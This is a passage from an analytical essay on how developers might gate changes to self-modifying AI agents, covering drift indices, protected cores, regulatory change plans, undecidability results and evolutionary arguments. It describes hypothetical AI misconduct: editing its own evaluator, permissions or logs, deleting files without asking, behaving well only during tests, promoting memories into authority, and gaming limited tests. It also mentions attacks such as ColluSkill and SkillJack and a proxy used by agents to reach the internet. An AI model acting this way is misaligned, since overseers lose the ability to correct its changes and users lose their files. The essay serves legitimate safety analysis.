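Hölder's inequality still holds for this gate, but C is no longer a constant, because more trials make safe and unsafe changes easier to tell apart. If the measurements follow bell curves, averaging 25 independent ones multiplies the separation by 5, which raises the ceiling from 87 safe changes to 597,000. Scrivens's extension of the theorem to changing distributions does not cover this case, because it requires the difference between P⁺ and P⁻ to stay bounded over all steps. Finite-sample tests with an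 error budget for the whole series also depend on more trials increasing the separation.

More trials help only if safe and unsafe versions differ by a fixed margin in what the trials measure. Suppose safe versions never fail and unsafe ones may fail as rarely as once in 10,000 trials. To keep to the same schedule, the gate would need about 46,000 trials without a failure for the first change and 322,000 for the millionth. If unsafe versions can come arbitrarily close to safe ones, or can behave well only during testing, no such schedule exists. A certified region has an advantage here because, once someone has drawn it, checking a distance takes almost no computation.

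### The property that the certificate covers

A certificate covers only the property that its developers wrote down. The robot's certificate covered its centre staying out of the obstacles on a fixed list of journeys, so it does not apply to a new journey or to the robot's edge brushing an obstacle. For GPT-2, Scrivens defined safety as keeping the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, below twice its starting value. A model could meet that standard and still give dangerous advice. The definition also made a large difference in the two Qwen runs, where the longer list of prompts led to 20 rejections and the shorter one to none.

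Distance is also a poor guide for changes to anything other than weights. Replacing "always" with "never" in the coding assistant's rule about asking before deletion changes only one word but reverses the rule. Developers could list the approved wordings instead, but then they would be certifying each version separately.

Even for weights, a certificate for the assistant's success rate would miss the unannounced deletions, just as a test of the average does. To certify that the assistant always asks before deleting, developers would need a margin for that behaviour and a limit on how fast training can reduce that margin. Nobody knows how to calculate a useful limit for a large language model.

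### Drift measures and their thresholds

Without a certificate, developers can still measure how far a system's behaviour has moved from the original and stop it at some limit. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Goal Drift Index, a weighted sum of four differences between a model's responses and those of the original model.

| Difference | What the index compares | Weight |
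| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning | Numerical representations of the two responses | 0.38 |
| Distribution | Recent responses as a group against the original ones | 0.29 |
| Structure | Length, number of lines, lists and blocks of code | 0.21 |
| Vocabulary | How often each word or word fragment appears | 0.12 |

Improvement stops if the index passes 0.44. In the experiments, the model Qwen3-8B worked on 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds each. Its scores rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on programming and from 0.689 to 0.805 on mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 on truthfulness. The average index for each kind of task was between 0.32 and 0.36. Each "improved" model came from giving the previous one an improvement prompt, so these changes were shallower than an edit to the weights. Sahoo and colleagues did not test the process without the safeguards, so the results do not show that the limit prevented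 any harm.

Despite its name, the index measures changes in responses, which may have nothing to do with goals. On the truthfulness tasks, separate checks found 170 violations, including 91 fabrications, while the average index was 0.354. A model that doubles the length of its answers gets the highest possible drift score for length, even if the longer answers are better. The coding assistant's unannounced deletions might barely raise the index, because "I deleted the old files" and "Shall I delete the old files?" use nearly the same words.

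Some of the measured drift may also be noise, because Sahoo and colleagues sampled responses with some randomness. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes a way to correct for such variation by running a non-updating copy of the agent through the same tasks and subtracting the copy's change from the result.

A drift measure can still reveal changes that a record of edits would not show. In the experiments in *Layered Mutability* (2026), reversing a visible edit to an agent left, on average, about 78% of the drift in its behaviour with one model and 80% with another. A developer who relied on the restored text would have thought the agent was back to normal.

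The limit of 0.44 came from 18 calibration tasks with three rounds each. People labelled which responses had drifted substantially, and the procedure picks the limit with the best F1 score, a measure of agreement that treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. That equal weighting is a judgement, though Sahoo and colleagues present their thresholds as coming from the data. A developer who thought a missed case ten times worse than a false alarm would probably set a lower limit using the same labels. Sahoo and colleagues say that new kinds of task require recalibration and that a system designed to evade the index might succeed. They add that staying close to the original gives little assurance of safety if the original was already misaligned.

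Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, observe that developers usually set limits on change by trial and error. In their method, people instead state what rate of violations they will tolerate, and data from an earlier version known to be safe determine how far the new version may depart from it. The method measures this departure with a likelihood ratio, which compares an action's probability under the new version with its probability under the old one.

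Suppose the old coding assistant deletes files without asking in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and its developers will tolerate 5. If no action may become more than five times as likely as before, the new version's rate cannot exceed 5 in 1,000, which it would reach only if every such deletion became five times as likely. The developers can loosen the limit if they find from the old version's records that the new one mostly changes harmless actions. The method controls the expected rate of violations, and it requires a reliable way to recognize a violation.

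A limit set this way is meaningful because it follows from a rate of harm that people have chosen, but it also restricts learning. An action that the old version would never have taken has an infinite likelihood ratio, so any finite limit rules it out. If the old assistant never issued a certain database command, the new one could not use it, however useful it might be.

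## The view that some parts must be off limits and the rest need approval

Limiting drift requires measuring how a system behaves, and for a large language model those measurements take a lot of resources and are incomplete. Many engineers instead put some parts of the system off limits, let the system change the rest, and have a person approve the larger changes.

A gate can apply such a rule without predicting what the changed system will do. For the coding assistant, the gate only has to check that a revision changes only files the assistant is allowed to change. This takes milliseconds per version, whereas tests for rare failures have to start over with each one. A forbidden edit shows up in the files even if the candidate behaves well during tests and badly afterward. The operating system can also deny the assistant write access to protected files, so that forbidden edits never reach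 the gate.

### The protected core

The usual design protects the system's goal, its permissions, the evaluator that scores it and the log of its actions. The coding assistant could misuse access to any of them.

| Protected part | What the assistant could do if it could edit this part |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | Redefine success as passing the tests, with no mention of the user's files |
| Permissions | Give itself the right to delete files without confirmation |
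| Evaluator | Remove the test cases that it fails |
| Log | Erase the entry that links a deletion to a change in its instructions |

Everything else can change, but some changes need more scrutiny than others. The assistant might store memories on its own, adopt a new tool only after automatic tests, and rewrite its control code only when a developer agrees. Developers keep every version so that they can compare it with the next one and restore it if something goes wrong. Wei and colleagues consider this easier for text and code than for weights. People can read an edited instruction, but they may need experiments to explain why two sets of weights behave differently.

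A system that cannot change its evaluator could still widen its own permissions. Wei and colleagues protect the final assessment, which covers the scoring, the verification of outcomes and the records that decide the result. But permissions, approvals, activity logs and sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running code) belong to the harness, which the system revises. Wei and colleagues also call for independent safeguards on what a running system may access and on consequential actions. These safeguards would solve the problem, provided the system cannot edit them.

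Robots need a similar arrangement. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) describe a humanoid robot with two loops. In the fast loop, the robot acts without changing itself. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, it proposes updates to itself, and each update must fall inside an admissible region under human oversight. They find that developers increasingly put what a robot learns after deployment into small, removable modules and leave the main weights alone. They also find that safeguards largely don't cover changes to the robot's record of its own body, such as its sensor calibration. If that record gives the wrong arm length, the robot will reach differently even if its control policy hasn't changed.

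Not everyone would put the goal in the core. *Boundary Conditions for Self‑Modification* (2025), a post on an independent blog about an approach called Axionic Alignment, proposes the reverse. An agent may change its strategies, beliefs, hardware and even its values, because fixed values would preserve whatever mistakes they contain. What it may not change are the structures that make it an agent at all:

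- a continuous self that links its past, present and future
- the ability to compare possible futures as its own choices
- the ability to revise its own values
- a concept of agency that it applies equally to others built like it

It also may not permanently hand final control to a process that cannot reflect on what it is doing.

The post also claims that a reflective agent cannot coherently choose to destroy these structures. Even if that is true, an agent could destroy them by mistake, just as Fan and colleagues' smaller model ruined its own accuracy. The post offers no way to test whether a real system has such structures or to identify which of its files contain them. The boundary also allows an agent to adopt harmful values as long as it could still revise them. For example, it would allow an assistant to value a tidy disk above its users' files.

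### How a memory becomes a permission

The main objection to any structural boundary is that a changeable part can take over the function of a protected one.

Suppose the coding assistant's permission file, which it cannot edit, allows a deletion only if the user has agreed to it. One day a user tells the assistant that it doesn't need to ask about the build files in one project. Over the following weeks, the assistant's routines for tidying its memory and improving its workflow change the meaning of that remark.

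| Stage | What the system stores | What has widened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | "On 3 March, the user said not to ask about build files in Project A." | Persistence, because the remark outlasts the session |
| Instruction | "Don't ask this user before deleting build files." | Scope, because it covers all the user's projects, and authority, because a record has become an order |
| Workflow rule | "Clear out generated files before each test run." | Scope, because it covers all users and more kinds of file |
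| Tool permission | A clean-up step that calls the delete tool with "user agreed" already filled in | Authority, because it now sets off an action |

Nobody has changed the permission file, which still requires the user's agreement. But the assistant now treats a stored remark as that agreement, even for files and users the remark was never about. Every edit that led to this was to a part the assistant is allowed to change.

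Chen and colleagues, whose survey appeared in October 2026, propose checking each step as well as each part. Their transition test asks whether stored information gains persistence, authority or scope as the system transforms it, and whether anything authorizes the gain. They write a step as

(s, ℓ, σ) → (s′, ℓ′, σ′)

Here, s is the place that holds the information, such as memory or a workflow, ℓ is the information's safety attributes, including its source, scope and authority, and σ is the context in which the system is working. Each step also has an operation, such as summarizing or copying, and a condition that authorizes it. ℓ can change while the wording of a sentence stays the same, so a gate that compares only the text will miss the change.

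The test treats permission to store something as separate from permission to act on it. A step is a promotion if it gives evidence from a single episode a more lasting, general or action-guiding role. A promotion is safe only if it meets four conditions:

1. The new role has its own authorization.
2. The limits on the original information still hold in the new setting.
3. The system has not discarded evidence against the new rule.
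4. People can still trace the new version back to its source.

The assistant's first memory causes no trouble because it only records what the user said, with the date and project. The instruction fails the second condition because it omits the project. If the summary had kept the words "in Project A", the assistant could have stopped asking in that project alone. The workflow rule fails the first condition because one user's remark cannot authorize a rule for everyone. If another user had complained about a missing file and the assistant had omitted the complaint, the rule would also fail the third condition.

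This test is partly structural and partly functional. The gate has to identify what role a piece of information plays, which takes more judgement than comparing two lists of files but does not require predicting behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also describe work by Zhang and Zhang on whether a permission people have already given should survive a change to the system that holds it. In Zhang and Zhang's model, each permission comes with a set of changes it can survive and a fixed limit on what it can ever allow. For example, a user might let the coding assistant empty the build folder. This permission could survive a new style guide but lapse if the assistant rewrites its file handling. The assistant would then have to ask again, even though emptying the folder is still within the limit.

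Chen and colleagues derived their framework from a review of 683 papers and offer it as a way to trace failures, not as a finished gate. It depends on labels that language models easily lose. A summary can keep a claim but drop its source, and after several rounds of summarizing and retrieval, people may be unable to tell where a rule came from. Weights have no separate entries to label. Checking items one at a time can also miss a harmful combination. The survey describes an attack called ColluSkill, in which several incomplete skills combine into a harmful workflow.

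A part's role can change even when the part itself doesn't. In the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, a proxy that the agents were allowed to use for downloading software packages became a route to the internet. Checking the proxy against a list of protected parts would have revealed no problem. Chen and colleagues treat the attack as a related case, because the public reports are not direct evidence that the agents had modified themselves.

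### What regulators treat as a new system

Regulators of medical devices have faced a milder version of this problem for years. After a company gets approval for one version of a program, it will want to retrain it. Requiring a new application for every update would slow improvements from reaching patients, but the first approval would mean little if later updates needed none.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer settle the matter beforehand with a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and follows a version from December 2024. As Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains, the FDA authorizes the planned modifications as part of the first marketing application. According to Vecchione,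 in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should contain:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

A hypothetical plan for software that finds tumours in chest scans might allow retraining every three months on scans from new hospitals and require each new version to find at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. The impact assessment would consider, for example, whether retraining could make the program worse at finding small tumours.

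*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that its plan covers. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, which generally require a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or gives the device a substantially different use. Teaching the tumour software to diagnose pneumonia, for example, would require a new submission. A manufacturer also cannot loosen its plan on its own, because the plan is part of what the FDA authorized. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance itself creates no legally enforceable duties.

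The FDA therefore distinguishes changes that people foresaw from changes they did not, and even a foreseen change must pass its tests. This works well when a manufacturer can describe its updates in advance. But people want self-modifying agents largely because such agents find improvements that nobody described, and those improvements would fall outside the plan.

The EU's AI Act draws a similar line for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains how the Act treats later changes. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance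 with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that was assessed. The changed system then counts as new and needs another assessment. A company that makes such a change to someone else's system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, in the first assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

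The European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on modification when CERRE published its paper in June 2026. CERRE gives several examples that the guidelines would need to settle. A retailer that ranks job applicants with a high-risk system might retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, which could slightly alter the system's performance for different groups of people. The retailer might also change the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page, without any new data or code. Or the vendor might switch to a newer underlying language model. Whether any of these is a substantial modification depends partly on what the first assessment covered, so a provider can make later changes easier by defining that assessment broadly.

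CERRE's hospital example shows that an update covered by a plan declared in advance can still cause problems in another system. One system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward afterwards, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients. Under the plan, the first vendor retrains its system on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the second vendor validated its alarms on the old risk scores, so they may now be less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

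Most of these duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports a 12-month delay, to 2 August 2028. Systems lawfully on the market by the relevant date can stay there without additional duties while their design remains the same, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A significant design change ends that protection, so a system that redesigned itself could make its provider subject to the full requirements.

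These rules probably would not apply to the coding assistant, because writing software is not a listed high-risk use. General-purpose systems also have no initial conformity assessment to judge later changes against. CERRE warns that an agent may begin to contribute to a high-risk purpose through its own actions, even if no one deployed it for that purpose, and that the Act's rule on changes of purpose is poorly suited to such cases.

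### Whether people can keep up

Some researchers would make human approval the boundary. In March 2024, a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. One of its red lines is that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* reported that the statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

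This red line applies regardless of which part of the system changes or how the system behaves afterwards. Read literally, it would forbid a memory system that stores lessons from its own successes without approval. The wording sets no minimum size for a change, though the signatories may have had larger changes in mind.

Approval protects people only if they examine what they approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how code review changed at a software company after its chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90%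 of its pull requests as written by AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved about twice as many as before without comment. By these figures, about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review.

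A reviewer may read a change carefully and have no comments, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But these measures miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that will be hard to maintain, and a growing number of pull requests lowers the share that are reversals. The changes were also to ordinary software, where a reviewer can often see whether a new feature works. A new instruction for an agent may cause harm weeks later, in a task the reviewer never imagined.

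A self-modifying agent could put much more pressure on its reviewers. Suppose the coding assistant works through 200 sessions a day and proposes one change to itself after each. At 15 minutes per proposal, review would take 50 hours a day, more than full-time work for six people. Reviewing only the largest 1 in 20 would cut that to two and a half hours, but something would have to sort the proposals by size, and that sorting is itself a gate. The edit that dropped the words "in Project A" would have looked like one of the smallest, so it would have gone unreviewed.

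Automated reviewers can check changes to the parts that are not off limits. Nguyen and colleagues see the same shift in robotics, where world models, which are learned simulations that predict what will happen, are replacing people in verifying updates. In their scheme, the world model's parameters are part of the robot's memory, which the robot updates. Unless developers keep a separate frozen copy of the world model, the robot can alter the model that checks its updates, and gate integrity is lost.

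### What rollback leaves behind

If a bad change gets through, developers can roll the system back to an earlier version. This reduces the harm, but it restores only what they have saved.

Suppose the coding assistant adopts its new instructions and then deletes files without saying so in 3 of every 1,000 tasks. If it handles 1,000 tasks a day and somebody notices after two weeks, it will have deleted files in 42 tasks. Restoring the old instructions will prevent further deletions but will not bring back the files. An agent that sends emails, places orders or changes a customer's database can also have effects that restoring a saved version won't undo.

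Chen and colleagues point out that someone else may use an agent's output as a premise, or the output may trigger an automatic process, long after the run that produced it. If the assistant has written its clean-up step into a shared template, other agents may keep copying that step after the assistant has returned to its old instructions.

Even inside the system, removing the source of a problem may not remove its effects. A faulty memory may already have shaped a skill, a workflow rule and an entry in a search index. In SkillJack, another attack that Chen and colleagues describe, the planted behaviour can persist after the records behind it are gone. In the *Layered Mutability* experiments, most of the drift likewise remained after a visible edit was reversed. Developers can avoid this by restoring every component to an earlier state at once, but they then lose everything useful the system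 has learned since.

Chen and colleagues found little research on whether repairs reach everything that came from a bad change, or whether they last once the system starts adapting again. Showing that a repair works is harder than showing that an attack does, because an attack needs only one path to succeed, while a repair must cover every place where the bad influence could become active again.

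Developers can make some outside effects easier to reverse, for example by keeping deleted files in a holding folder for 30 days. They can also check each action when it happens, whatever the system has stored. Chen and colleagues argue that permission to store an item cannot replace a decision about the present task, user and effect. The coding assistant's delete tool could accept only a confirmation the user has just given, not one from memory. That would stop the old remark from authorizing a deletion, but the user who asked not to be bothered about build files would have to confirm every deletion.

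## The view that no general boundary can be drawn

Every gate described so far lets some harmful changes through, refuses many useful ones, or does both. Some theorists think better engineering cannot remove these errors, because no general rule separates adaptive from unsafe learning. Some of their arguments rule out only a perfect boundary, while others, if they succeed, would also rule out a cautious boundary with an acceptable error rate.

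### Rice's theorem

The mathematical argument begins with the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever finish. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program will finish, and then does the opposite.

H. G. Rice extended this result in 1953 to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property. This is true even of very simple properties. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of whether a program adds 1 to a number.

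Suppose a company wants a checker that can tell, for any possible version of the coding assistant, whether it would ever delete a file without asking. The proof that no such checker exists goes as follows.

1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Write a version of the assistant that first runs M on w in a sealed-off environment, where M cannot touch the user's files. If M finishes, the assistant deletes one of those files without asking.
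3. This version is unsafe if M finishes on w, and safe if M runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the assistant would therefore reveal whether M finishes on w.
5. Since M and w could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The same steps work for other functional properties, with a suitable behaviour in place of the deletion. They don't work for structural properties, because a reviewer can check those without running the program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting. A reviewer can likewise check whether a revision changes the assistant's permission file without running the assistant.

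The theorem also concerns a single procedure that works for all programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem does not rule out an answer in a particular case. For example, a developer can easily establish that a program that only prints the date never deletes a file.

### Undecidability results about alignment

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies Rice's theorem to AI models. It assumes that people have written a judge function that classifies any output as acceptable or unacceptable. Even then, no program can determine for every model whether all its outputs would pass, so the difficulty remains even if people agree completely about what they want.

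*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a similar result about corrigibility, which is roughly an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. No procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The paper focuses on hacked agents, but the result covers any agent, including those that have modified themselves.

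Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every change that improves an agent and reject all others. They construct a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. The proof assumes only that improvement depends on behaviour and that programs can behave in at least two ways, one better than the other.

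Moser and colleagues also show that no gate procedure can always find a single improvement in a list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Random choices don't help if the gate's chance of error must be at most one-third for every candidate.

They acknowledge that their result about accepting and rejecting single candidates comes close to restating Rice's theorem. They also give a method for constructing, for any particular gate, a candidate that it classifies wrongly. Wrongly rejecting such a candidate does little harm, since hardly anyone needs a program that behaves well only because a gate has rejected it. A wrong acceptance is more worrying, because a system that could predict its gate's decisions might produce a harmful candidate that passes.

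Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for some rules governing how systems change, no procedure can tell in advance for every system whether its next change would alter its safety status. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

That conclusion does not follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and after the change it answers no input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe can predict the result of the change. The only undecidable question is whether the program was safe to begin with. A system can also keep a certificate while its behaviour changes. If the coding assistant's control code stays fixed and cannot reach the delete function without first asking the user, the assistant can learn new ways to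 write reports without losing the guarantee.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that adding a supervisor only moves the problem to the supervisor. A supervisor that can follow everything a general system does must be just as general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But the proof assumes that each supervisor also modifies itself. Developers can freeze a supervisor so that it doesn't get worse, though it will keep making any mistakes it already makes.

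### What a gate can still do

A gate can reject every change it cannot verify, for example by requiring a proof of safety. Under Rice's theorem, such a gate can avoid accepting any unsafe change, but it must also reject infinitely many safe ones. If it rejected only finitely many, developers could list those as exceptions and have a perfect gate, which the theorem rules out.

Refusing some safe changes may matter little in practice, because the refused changes could all be programs that nobody would write. Many programming languages reject some programs that would have run correctly, because the compiler cannot verify them. Programmers usually rewrite the code so that the compiler accepts it. A self-modifying system could likewise rewrite a change that its gate refused.

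Developers can also build systems that are easy to verify. In their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo and colleagues suggest starting with a few components proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. This yields infinitely many safe systems, even though no one can sort all possible systems into safe and unsafe. They also describe a filter that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. If the coding assistant tried to delete something without confirmation, the filter could replace the deletion with a question to the user.

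The filter works for any model that is sure to finish its computation, but it checks one output at a time. An agent's repeated actions may do harm together even if each looks acceptable. For example, the filter might let the assistant move a file to a temporary folder and, an hour later, empty that folder. Melo and colleagues therefore also want the whole system to stop after a limited number of steps, so that people can in principle check everything it might do.

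The last reply is that real computers are finite. A machine with limited memory must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, so someone with enough time could work out everything it will ever do. But few systems are small enough for this. If the coding assistant reads just 1,000 characters, each with 256 possible values, it has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible inputs. Gumbau Mezquita compares the problem to chess, which is finite but has far too many positions for anyone to work through.

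Limiting how long the system runs makes checking easier. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* shows that a randomized procedure can decide safety over a fixed number of steps in polynomial time, which keeps the work manageable as the problem grows. Moser and colleagues likewise show that a gate with a limited list of proposals and a limited time to run each one can find an improvement whenever one exists, by running them all.

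These guarantees cover only what happens within the limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise the score on the limited test and lower the true score. Suppose the coding assistant's tests last an hour. Each new version might finish one more task in that hour but also leave behind a process that deletes a few more files the next day. A gate based only on the tests would accept every version. Developers can reduce this risk by also using later evidence, such as user complaints, but that evidence comes only after some damage.

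Undecidability thus rules out a gate that is right about every possible program. It does not set a minimum error rate for the changes a real system will propose, so a gate that is usually right and rejects doubtful cases is still possible.

### Selection for whatever persists

An argument from evolution, if it succeeded, would also rule out cautious boundaries. Some writers on AI risk imagine an AI system that maintains itself without people, keeps learning, and replaces its own hardware as it wears out. Such a system contains an enormous number of pieces of code and hardware that differ in many small ways. Pieces whose effects help them survive or spread become more common, whatever goal the designers specified.

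This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a company runs many copies of the coding assistant, each with its own learned instructions, and 1% of them have stopped asking before they delete files. These copies seem quicker to users, so their numbers grow 10% faster each month than those of the other copies. After four years they make up about half the total, although the designers wanted every copy to ask. A gate that checks edits would not detect the spread, because copying an assistant involves no new edit.

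Proponents of the argument say that any controller built to find and remove harmful variants can model only a small part of what all the variants do in the world, so the harmful variants that survive will be those it fails to detect. If the controller also learns, something has to correct its errors, and something else has to correct the corrector. They also point out that machines need different conditions from living bodies and can tolerate a wider range of temperatures. They conclude that the system would eventually make the world uninhabitable for people. One estimate is that this would take a few hundred years at most, though the person who made it leaves the calculation of actual rates to others.

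Critics object that computers can copy software exactly and compare it with a stored original, so a system could protect its central values by keeping many identical copies. They also argue that a feedback loop between code and the world isn't enough for evolution, which needs variants that compete and sometimes die out. A single system without rivals might keep updating its beliefs without ever changing its priorities. One critic accepts that some selection would occur, but expects a very capable system to correct errors so well that the effect might not be measurable before the sun dies. Another worries that the argument proves too much, because it seems to imply that no lasting system could have a stable preference for anything except its own survival.

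Proponents answer that comparing code with a stored original can detect a changed bit but cannot show how unchanged code will behave in new circumstances. They add that even a single system has many parts that need replacing, so selection can act on those parts.

Some variant would probably have an advantage eventually, and selection would then favor it. But that does not show that selection would outpace correction. In the example of the copied assistants, a monthly inspection that found and removed 20% of the copies that don't ask would make them rarer, because 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The argument includes no estimate of either rate. It gives developers a good reason to monitor whole populations of agents, but it does not show that a cautious boundary must fail.

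### Safety in closed systems

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a group of agents cannot simultaneously keep evolving, learn only from one another in complete isolation, and stay as safe as it was at the start.

They represent human standards by π*, an ideal distribution of outputs, and the outputs the agents train on in round t by another distribution, Pₜ. Their measure of how unsafe the system has become is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

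D(π* ‖ Pₜ) = Σ π*(z) log( π*(z) / Pₜ(z) )

where the sum covers every possible output z. The divergence is large when the system rarely produces outputs that people would want often. The group is isolated if its next state depends only on its present state and not on any new information about π*:

P(next state | present state, π*) = P(next state | present state)

It follows from a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, that the group's information about π* can never increase.

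The information need not decrease either. A system that kept a fixed file of rules, for example, would lose none of the information in that file. Wang, Li and colleagues need two further conditions to show that safety declines. The system must already produce some important safe behaviour so rarely that a round of training data is likely to contain few or no examples of it. They also assume that a behaviour tends to become less likely after a round with no examples of it or anything similar.

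Suppose the coding assistant trains on 1,000 of its own outputs in each round, and it asks before a deletion in 1 output in 1,000. Each round then has a 37% chance of containing no examples of asking. If the assistant then asks less often, later rounds are even more likely to contain none, and once the rate falls to 1 in 10,000 the chance is 90%. A rare safe behaviour could plausibly disappear this way, but this does not show that safety is "always vanishing", as the paper's full title claims. The paper's corollary describes the decline only as typical.

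The researchers also collected conversations from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and other agents joined it and began writing doctrine. In another, some agents added details to a plan for destroying human civilization. The researchers chose these conversations as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such conversations are. They also don't show that any agent has made a lasting change to itself.

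Their experiment provides better evidence. The researchers put agents based on Qwen3-8B through 20 rounds of self-evolution. In one version, an agent wrote questions, another learned to answer them, and both updated their weights. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers used an automated attack to try to make the agents comply with 50 harmful requests. In the version that changed weights, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The attack became more successful in both versions, but more slowly in the one with memory. Scores on TruthfulQA, an 817-question test of truthfulness, also fell in both versions, and faster in the one with memory.

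But no group of agents in the experiment received outside feedback, so the results do not show that isolation caused the decline. The agents might have declined just as much if people had regularly corrected them.

In theory, outside feedback makes a large difference. If people add ten examples of asking before deleting to each round of the coding assistant's training, every round will include that behaviour. Someone still has to realize that the behaviour needs protecting, and the theorem doesn't establish how many examples are enough. Wang, Li and colleagues also suggest filtering the training data with fixed rules or human review, returning to an earlier version if the agents drift too far, and deleting unsafe memories, but they did not test any of these measures. Since most cautious gates rely on tests or approval from people, the theorem is mainly a problem for developers who want to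 remove people altogether.

### Gradual change and arbitrary cut-offs

Even someone who could predict a system's behaviour perfectly would have to decide how much change is too much. The sorites paradox shows why this is difficult. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap. If that is always true, a heap reduced one grain at a time is still a heap when only one grain is left.

Suppose the coding assistant asks before each of 1,000 deletions, and everyone considers it safe. Removing one question, so that it asks 999 times, seems too small a change to make it unsafe, and so does reducing the number again to 998. If removing one question never makes the assistant unsafe, then an assistant that never asks is also safe. Developers can avoid this conclusion by requiring at least 980 questions, but then they must accept a version that asks 980 times and reject an almost identical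 one that asks 979 times.

Philosophers disagree about whether there is a sharp line that nobody can find or a range of cases that are neither safe nor unsafe. A gate can be useful either way. People accept a speed limit of 50 km/h even though driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous, because a limit near 50 prevents driving at 100. Developers could also accept versions that ask at least 990 times, reject those that ask fewer than 950 times, and have a person decide the rest. These limits would be just as arbitrary, but mistakes near them would matter less.

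The paradox is a more serious problem for a gate that compares each version only with its predecessor, because such a gate in effect relies on the premise that one fewer question never matters. As with drift, the remedy is a cut-off measured against a fixed original, and it works even if the cut-off is arbitrary. Vagueness is therefore a reason to give up on an exact boundary, but also a reason to give a cautious boundary a firm cut-off.

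### Whose values count

People also have to decide whose values the gate should apply. Suppose the coding assistant's original instructions classify log files, which record what a program has done, as clutter to delete without asking. This is a mistake because some users need the logs for audits. The assistant is considering two changes to its values. One would make it value logs and ask before deleting them. The other would make it value only speed and stop asking before it deletes any file.

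| Change | By the old values | By the new values | By the values of users who need their files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
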